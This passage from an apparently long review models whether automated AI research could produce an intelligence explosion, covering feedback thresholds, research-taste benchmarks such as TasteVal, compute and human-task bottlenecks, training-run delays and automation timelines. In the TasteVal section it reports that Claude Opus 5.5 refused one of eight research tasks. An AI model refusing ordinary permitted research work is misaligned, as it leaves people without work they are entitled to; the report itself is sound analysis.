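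The 49 per cent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he points out that it isn't a probability that AI progress will accelerate. Those ranges also tend to give a lower return to capability than his central estimate. About 70 per cent of the values he allows for $k$, and a similar share for $\sigma$, are below his central ones, so the median capability return in the simulations is only 2.01.

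The finding that efficiency is the likelier constraint is more robust, although it too depends on how Tadepalli distinguishes capability from efficiency. In his model, quality and quantity are still interchangeable within each task. Enough mediocre copies choosing experiments can match one brilliant copy, so the puzzle about Radford returns on a smaller scale. An AI that became far better than any person at choosing research directions would appear in the model only as a more efficient one. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, and that the model omits the compute that experiments use.

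### What one point of capability has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues don't divide research into tasks. They ask how much more research a lab gets done when its AI becomes more capable, whatever the reason. In their model, progress in algorithmic efficiency accelerates on its own if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

In other words, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency has to come back round the loop as more than another 1 per cent.

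They estimate $r$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. With capability measured by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5. The remaining term therefore has to be greater than

$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.154.$$

On this scale, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. The condition is met if each point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

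To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by then engineers at Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI in a company survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

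Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also describes only engineering, which is one part of research. For both reasons, the true average was probably below 9 per cent.

But the gain per point may have risen over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain had risen steadily from zero and averaged 9 per cent, the latest point would have added about 17 per cent, just above the threshold. With a smaller total gain, the latest point would be below the threshold.

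The threshold is also uncertain. If $r$ were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, each point would need to add only 8 per cent, and the recent average would be enough. If $r$ were 0.63, their corresponding figure for fixed compute, the threshold would rise to 24 per cent. The index may also gain less from each doubling of efficiency than Cunningham and colleagues assume. If it gains 3.4 points rather than 4.5, the threshold rises to about 20 per cent. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and describe the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model.

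### An exchange rate between quality and quantity

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an indirect way to estimate this effect. They write the labour that AI supplies as

$$C^{\gamma}K,$$

where $C$ is capability, $K$ is the compute that runs the AI, and $\gamma$ is the value of better researchers relative to more of them. Their range for $\gamma$ is 0.15 to 0.3. On their scale, one more index point is therefore worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies.

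A doubling of training efficiency, at 4.5 points, would be worth as much as having two to four times as many copies. Davidson and Houlden's figure of two doublings, or four times as many copies, is at the top of this range. At the bottom, making an AI smarter by this much would be worth no more than halving the cost of running it.

The values of $\gamma$ come from research on how far extra computation at run time can make up for less in training. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this research is out of date and that they had to combine two studies with different tasks and models. The research also covers only cases where such a trade is possible. If a weaker model can't solve a problem however long it works, there is no exchange rate to measure, and those are the cases that make the Radford puzzle interesting.

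How much $\gamma$ matters depends on how much of the research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a lab divides its budget efficiently, so that the share it spends on an input equals that input's elasticity. The gain in research effort from one more point is then $\gamma$ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Each point would add 3 to 6 per cent if that share were 20 per cent, and 15 to 30 per cent if it were 100 per cent, which is roughly at or above the threshold. No company publishes its share, but the share has probably been rising, which makes the loop stronger even if $\gamma$ stays the same.

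### Research taste

Choosing experiments is probably the best example of work where more copies can't easily replace a better researcher. Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. A researcher with good taste learns more from the same compute, which is especially valuable when the supply of chips is fixed. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes taste as a multiplier on compute. It also separates taste in choosing problems from taste in choosing experiments.

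The December 2025 version of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes taste the main driver of takeoff. It defines taste as the amount of progress a researcher gets from a given set of experiments. The model gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1, and someone better than 99.9 per cent of researchers a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

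Extra compute has diminishing returns in the model, so an ordinary researcher would need more than seven times the compute to match the best researcher in a thousand. But a gap of 3.7 in taste makes exceptional researchers look more replaceable than the Radford puzzle suggests. The model also averages taste across a company's researchers, which may understate how much the few with the best taste matter, because they often decide what everyone else works on.

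The model places AI on the same scale and moves it up by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. An AI nine standard deviations above the human median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment, before the model applies an upper limit on taste. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far. Even within the human range, the main check was a survey of twelve people, which suggested that a standard deviation is worth about the same near the top as in the middle.

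The condition for acceleration is a version of the Jones equation. Suppose the number of experiments is fixed and taste doubles $m$ times whenever effective compute doubles. Taste is then proportional to $A^m$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, and

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{m-\beta}.$$

Growth speeds up if $m > \beta$, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 41 per cent harder, so taste must improve by more than 41 per cent per doubling. The AI Futures Project calls this outcome a taste-only singularity, because it needs no extra compute and no further improvement in coding. With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose in December 2025, it occurred in 38 per cent of simulations. The project has since revised the model, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)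 explains.

This loop doesn't require more AI researchers, so a forecaster who leaves out taste may underestimate how fast takeoff could be. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives this warning about its own model, which doesn't separate taste from software engineering.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that a researcher with enough taste could infer the next design from old results, without any new experiments. But researchers acquire taste largely by running experiments, and what they have learned becomes less useful as the field moves into untested areas. An AI could absorb every published result very quickly and still need new experiments to keep its judgement up to date.

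### TasteVal

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how good AI's research taste was. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it by having AI models and human experts direct experiments under the same conditions. The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks in AI research, such as improving training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In a sample task released outside the benchmark, the researcher must select the best tenth of a large collection of raw web pages in nine languages for training a small language model.

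The AI or human researcher describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on one GPU, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task sets the standard.

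The main measure is how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and an AI reaches it in 20, the AI is twice as compute-efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so its score covers the other seven. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly salary.

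The comparison is with the best expert on each task, so no single person set the standard throughout. There were 24 experts and eight tasks, so each task's best expert was presumably the best of about three. These were strong researchers, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but the best of thirty would have been harder to beat. The results also varied enormously between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's score.

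The trend depends on the measure. Compute efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The quality of a model's final result, relative to the best expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. So recent models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their final results haven't improved nearly as fast. Quicker results are useful to a lab that is short of chips. But if research depends on getting further than anyone has before, the slower trend may be more relevant.

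### What the fixed coding agent leaves untested

Using the same coding agent for everyone separates choosing experiments from carrying them out, so the 2.3 doesn't measure whether Opus 5.5 could implement its own ideas. The researcher never sees the code, so the test doesn't reward skill at spotting subtle bugs or noticing something odd in the logs. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a different coding agent could change both the scores and the trend.

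The arrangement might also put people at a disadvantage. Most experts are used to writing or at least reading the code for their experiments, and many ideas come from looking closely at what went wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether the split held AI back by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. They found no detectable difference between its scores alone (0.80) and with the split (0.84). They report no similar check for the experts, so some of the AI's lead could come from the experts having to work in an unfamiliar way.

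The tasks are also cleaner than most research, because they run on one chip and have a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the compute efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts didn't try the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

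Jaffe and Sherburn's records of the experiments show some weaknesses in Claude Fable 5.1's judgement. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

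None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and a few modified an existing one. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, perhaps because nobody needed an original idea to do well in 40 hours. The result may therefore not mean that the models lack originality, and TasteVal can't show whether AI could replace a researcher like Radford.

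TasteVal also supplies the problems, so it doesn't test skill at choosing them. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing this. Models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those judgements 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the researchers' judgements could be wrong. But the result suggests that AI's taste in problems may be well behind its taste in experiments.

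### More thinking or a better model

TasteVal also includes a small test of whether more thinking can replace a better researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the set-up for Opus 5.0 so that it had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results, and decided beforehand what would make it stop an experiment. Its compute efficiency rose by 38 per cent, although the interval runs from a 14 per cent loss to a 118 per cent gain. The total cost rose by 53 per cent.

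With the extra thinking, Opus 5.0 did about as well as Opus 5.5, as far as one can tell from the data, but cost 42 per cent more to run. This fits the idea of an exchange rate between quantity and quality for neighbouring models. It isn't evidence that quantity could make up for a large gap, such as the one between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, whose scores differ 85-fold.

### What the taste trend would imply

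Since December 2025, compute efficiency on TasteVal has doubled with each 4.6-point gain on the Epoch index. A doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so taste would double roughly once for every doubling of effective compute. In the AI Futures Model's terms, $m$ would be close to 1, and taste alone could sustain an acceleration if $\beta$ were below 1. Before December 2025, each doubling in efficiency took a 15.7-point gain, which implies an $m$ of about 0.3.

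Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, using settings that its co-developer Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that research at the largest scale follows the same trend as tasks on one chip, and that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments. The results from TASTE give some reason to doubt the last assumption.

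They also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes a lab's experiments about 15 per cent more productive. Let $S_K$ be the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and $S_E$ the share that goes on experiments directed by AI. The condition for acceleration becomes

$$\gamma S_K + 0.151\,S_E > 0.154.$$

In a fully automated lab the two shares add up to 1. A $\gamma$ of about 0.16 is enough if they are equal, and 0.21 is enough even if experiments take 95 per cent of the budget. Most of Cunningham and colleagues' range of 0.15 to 0.3 would therefore satisfy the condition. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, only values in the upper half of that range can satisfy the condition, and none do once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

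## Experiments, training time and tasks that stay human as limits

Better research taste lets a lab learn more from each experiment, but a fixed stock of chips still limits how many experiments it can run. The lab also has to wait for long training runs to finish, and may depend on people for part of the work. Any of these limits could hold back progress, however many AI researchers the lab has. How much they do depends on how easily the lab can substitute plentiful inputs for scarce ones.

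### How one scarce input caps progress

Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. Let $K$ be the compute for experiments and $L$ the research labour, each as a multiple of today's level. Total research input is

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If $\sigma$ is above 1, $\rho$ is positive and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at today's level, $F$ can then never exceed $\gamma^{1/\rho}$.

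Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and $\rho$ is −0.2, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.83. The limit is $0.5^{-5}$, or 32. If the pace of progress is proportional to research input, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. The table shows the speed-up for this and two other values of $\sigma$.

| Research labour compared with today | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
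|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

The limit also depends heavily on the weights. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds in their calculation for OpenAI. With that weight and the same $\rho$, the limit falls from 32 to 7.6.

A 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year's progress into about 12 days. But it wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research input could no longer grow. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, so even with unlimited labour, progress would return to today's pace after five doublings. If $\beta$ is 0.5, that would take ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times as efficient. A shortage of compute could therefore prevent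 a self-sustaining explosion and still allow a very large burst of progress.

### Four companies and two answers

Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for AI research directly. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu inferred it from what AI companies bought as prices changed. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy a lot more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. In the formula, a company that keeps its costs down will choose

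$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant},$$

where $H$ is the number of human researchers, $w$ is their wage and $p$ is the price of compute. The slope of this line is $\sigma$.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose proportionally more than its relative price fell. The resulting estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58, meaning that companies bought about six times as much compute per employee each time its relative price halved. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in research labour would then multiply research input about 330-fold, and adding more labour would keep raising research input without limit.

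Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated $\sigma$ assuming that an experiment is useful only if it is close in size to the company's largest training run. They replaced compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, more researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more frontier-sized experiments.

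The same purchases can support both conclusions because frontier-sized experiments became more expensive while compute became cheaper. If the price of compute halves while frontier training runs use ten times as much compute, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. A company that spends far more on compute may be buying more because the price fell, or it may be paying more for experiments it can't do without.

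The uncertainty from the small sample matters less than the choice between these two versions. One estimate is more than two standard errors below 1 and the other is more than two above it, even with the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report. More data of the same kind might make both estimates more precise without bringing them closer together.

Each version is open to doubt. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the frontier training run to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. Companies may also have bought more compute because they found that larger models worked better, not because it was cheap. That would make compute look like a better substitute for researchers than it is.

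The version with frontier-sized experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, so the estimate can't reflect what companies did when they could run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

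### Whether experiments have to grow

Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They are unsure whether experiments do. In a 2025 essay, Tom Davidson of Forethought gave several reasons to doubt that compute would be such a tight limit.

Whitfill and Wu don't count better algorithms as a way to run more frontier-sized experiments. Better algorithms make a given experiment cheaper, but a doubling of efficiency also makes the lab's main training run twice as powerful, and a full-sized experiment has to grow to match. If such an experiment took three times the lab's research budget before the improvement, one at the new frontier still does.

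A lab could get around this by using the efficiency gain to shrink its training run. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses 75 for training and 25 for research. After efficiency doubles, it can train an equally capable model with 37.5 units, which leaves 62.5 for research. It can now run five times as many experiments at the scale of its main run. But its next model is no smarter than the last, so the lab gives up one of the main benefits of the improvement.

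Davidson also expects AI researchers to learn more from small models. If they can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size of the frontier run, the lab can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This would help a great deal, but Whitfill and Wu show that it doesn't change the condition for an explosion if the fraction stays at a thousandth. The limit keeps rising only if researchers can learn from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of the frontier run.

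Chan and colleagues point out that published scaling laws already let researchers use very small models to predict how well some large ones will do. But tiny experiments might have undervalued the transformer, so they may work badly for finding the next major method, even if they work well for refining a known one.

His other reply is about the formula itself. Economists estimate $\sigma$ from fairly modest changes in the ratio of one input to another, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands while compute stays the same. A 2025 study by the economist Alwyn Young, for example, put the elasticity between capital and labour at around 0.4 to 0.5. If that applied to AI research, with equal weights, unlimited labour would make progress at most 1.6 to 2 times as fast. It is hard to believe that any number of brilliant researchers, with unlimited time to plan each experiment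 and study its results, could at most double the pace.

People also reorganise their work when one input becomes plentiful, and short-run estimates can miss this. A lab with unlimited labour might prove mathematically that a method will work, or rewrite all its software to waste less computing time. But the formula is just as doubtful at the other extreme, because a $\sigma$ of 2.58 implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast without running any extra experiments.

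Over the past decade, frontier training runs grew so quickly that labs' capacity for frontier-sized experiments probably grew much more slowly than their total compute. If only those experiments mattered, software progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. The published measures show no clear slowdown, which is some evidence against a $\sigma$ close to zero. However, each larger generation of training runs may also have exposed new easy gains.

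Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. This method also suits AI research, since an agent can test a change and measure the result, but biology often depends on slow and expensive laboratory work.

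Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that more data isn't essential, partly because better software can reach the same ability with less data. Forethought does expect a slowdown once AI surpasses the human experts who now supply the best examples, because AI would then have to produce training material better than anything people have made.

### Tasks that stay human

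Human work can also be the scarce input. Charles Jones, whose equation underlies the standard model, observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In AI research, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues.

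Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. They treat an economy as a large set of tasks with a $\sigma$ of 0.3 between them, so a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of another. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of all costs. Total output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

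Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. If AI also made people's remote-capable cognitive work infinitely good, which Jones and Tonetti estimate is about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20 per cent. Even if AI did this for 95 per cent of the economy, output would rise only 3.6-fold.

This calculation assumes that workers don't move between tasks. If people originally did all the work, all tasks were equally important, and everyone then moved to the remaining 5 per cent, each of those tasks would get 20 times as much labour and output would rise about 72-fold. In an AI lab, researchers with the right skills might be able to switch from writing code to choosing experiments, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth for them.

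Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas that lead to more automation. In the March 2026 version of their paper, which they call preliminary, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than under steady growth if past trends in American business continue. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. If people always have to do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

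Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes.

These dates don't carry over easily to AI research. In the model, research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so a shortage of nurses or electricians holds back new ideas too. An AI lab depends on a much narrower set of tasks. The economy also starts slowly. Without weak links, Jones and Tonetti estimate the time to an explosion as

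$$\frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g},$$

where $g$ is the initial growth rate and $\Phi$ is the strength of the feedback, which leads to an explosion if it is above 1. In their computer-industry scenario, $\Phi$ is 2.06 and $g$ is 4.2 per cent a year, so the explosion takes about 23 years, which weak links stretch to about 40. If $g$ were 110 per cent, roughly the recent growth rate of training efficiency, the same feedback would take about ten months.

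### Whether automation can outrun the drag

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different estimate. In its model, AI workers raise output, some of the output pays for more computing hardware, and the new hardware runs more AI workers. AI also does research on algorithms and chips, which improves the workers themselves. In the model, growth becomes explosive once AI can do 13 per cent of workers' tasks in every sector, and automating 8 per cent is enough to double long-run growth.

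Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because research on chips has had unusually high returns. The gain comes from better hardware, so it wouldn't help an AI that improves only its own software.

Davidson and colleagues differ from Jones and Tonetti largely in their choice of $\sigma$. They set it to 1 to get the 13 per cent figure, so the tasks that people still do can't hold back the total. They acknowledge that this is a strong simplification and that bottlenecks are an important part of the economics of AI. An economy just above their threshold could also take many decades to explode.

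Past automation supports a lower value of $\sigma$. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in American business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. The share of income going to the owners of capital, which includes machines, rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. If $\sigma$ were 1 and tasks were about equally important, the two shares would have risen together. But the task figures are rough, because they come from asking ChatGPT when each task became automated. If automation actually happened half as fast, the estimated gap between machines' and people's yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to almost nothing.

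Davidson and colleagues argue that growth can still explode with a lower $\sigma$ if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and people remain essential for tasks that account for a tenth of today's research costs. If those people can't work any faster, total research input can rise at most tenfold. If AI then takes over half of those tasks, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if it takes over half of the rest, the limit rises to fortyfold.

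A steady pace of automation might be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For progress to keep accelerating, the share of tasks done by humans has to halve ever faster, which could happen if each improvement in AI also speeds up further automation. Tadepalli's two conditions for research inside an AI company similarly require capability and efficiency both to grow fast enough.

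This is mathematically possible, but there is little evidence on whether it will happen. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would hold back the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones proposes measuring the share of tasks AI can do in each field, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Most AI benchmarks address only the first two.

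### Waiting for training runs

Even a lab that had enough chips and had automated all its work would have to wait for its models to train, which can take three months or more for a leading model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when training runs would reach about nine months.

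The reason is that a lab that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date and the lab can't change its methods or chips once training begins. If technology improves at a continuous rate $g$, a run of length $T$ provides effective compute proportional to

$$T e^{-gT}.$$

This is greatest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold. These give a $g$ of about 1.4 a year, so the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would fall to about one month. A lab whose software was improving that quickly would therefore have a strong reason to shorten its training runs.

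Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much delay retraining would cause. Its central assumption is that the pace of software progress doubles after about five doublings of efficiency. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a lab must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model faster. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

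The delay from retraining is proportionally larger if progress would otherwise accelerate faster. In Chan and colleagues' example, the growth rate doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency, so one extra doubling adds nearly 40 per cent to the number needed. If the growth rate would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining halves the rate of acceleration.

Forethought also built a simple simulation in which AI research becomes fully automated while training runs are still long. The simulated lab uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half to keep training its AI. The table shows how long efficiency takes to become infinite, which in reality means the time to reach some other limit.

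| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with a 30-day initial run | Months with a 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long in these cases. The delay is much greater than 20 per cent because the simulation starts with software progress about ten times as fast as in 2025, but training runs that haven't been shortened to match. Labs have time to shorten their runs if automation arrives gradually, but the first few rounds are slow if it arrives suddenly.

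Both calculations assume that a lab can turn more efficient training into shorter training. This may become difficult, because a model learns through a long series of updates, each of which depends on the last. Ord's floor on generation time would also limit how short training runs could get.

A lab can avoid some of the wait for long training runs by improving a model it has already trained and using the new version within days or weeks. Forethought thinks large enough gains of this kind could allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch. Chan and colleagues agree that this might get around the delay but say it is unclear how far it can go. They know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an automated lab.

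### Steps that have to follow one another

Shorter training runs would still leave many smaller delays, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to decide what to try next. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and ten of those are spent waiting for experiments that have to happen in order. An unlimited number of researchers might eliminate the other 90 days, but the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up would be at most tenfold.

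This is one reason for the limit on parallel research that Trammell adds to the standard model. A lab's effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, its supply of researchers or its ability to use them all at once. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical estimates of $r$ contain little information about what happens when a lab suddenly has millions of AI researchers.

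A lab could save time by running experiments before it knows whether it will need them. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each result determines which of two experiments comes next. Working in order, the lab runs ten experiments. To finish in the time of one, it has to run all 1,023 experiments that might be needed. This uses up compute very quickly, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips has little to spare.

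Trammell illustrates how badly brute force fails by considering a test of every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1. Merely storing all these versions with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Good judgement can rule out nearly all of them, but researchers develop some of that judgement from the results of earlier experiments.

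Coordination also limits parallel work. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work together on one project, as an example of technology that raises this limit. Copies also share blind spots, which are harder to deal with. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could give each copy a different way of thinking, and might eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

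None of this shortens an experiment that takes a long time to run. Trammell points out that faster chips would help, but an AI that improves only its own software would not have them. It could use smaller models, which train faster and need less compute, if their results still hold at full size.

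## How long until AI research is automated

These limits apply to a lab that has already handed its research over to AI. No lab has done so yet, and forecasts for this and similar milestones range from early 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but a lot of it exists because forecasters are predicting different events.

### Four milestones

The easiest milestone is AI writing most of the code, and at least one leading company has passed it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

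Replacing software engineers is harder. The AI Futures Project calls an AI that could do this an Automated Coder. An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Researchers also have to decide what to try and what the results mean, so most forecasters expect AI to replace them later. The project calls an AI that could replace them a Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

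The last milestone is research that needs no human input, in which each AI system designs and builds its successor. Anthropic calls this full recursive self-improvement.

The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are weaker milestones than their names suggest, because both definitions compare AI working alone with people working alone. Suppose a lab's researchers would make 1 unit of progress a month alone, its AI systems would make 3 alone, and together they make 5. The lab would rather give up the people than the AI, but without the people its progress would still fall by 40 per cent.

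Dates for different milestones can't be compared directly. Someone could expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and also expect AI to outperform professionals in every office job in 2047. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for general AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as the technology allows, so its dates leave out the chance that a government slows it down.

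### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simplest forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which at first doubled about every seven months. For the period since 2024, Chan and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about three months and Anthropic estimates about four. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

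The choice of period explains some of this. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes. A year later Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. That is 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second. The doubling time is therefore 3.2 months over the full two years and four months over the second year alone.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, and reaching that horizon would take five more doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 20 months, so AI would complete half of three-month projects by December 2027.

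A lab couldn't leave its projects to a system that fails at half of them unless it could easily tell which ones had failed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) that the best model reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of up to 70 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon at 50 per cent success is 12 hours, about ten times as long, so reaching the same task length at 80 per cent takes roughly 3.4 more doublings. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at both success rates.

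| Doubling time | Three-month projects, 50% success | Three-month projects, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | December 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 5 months | May 2028 | Late 2029 |
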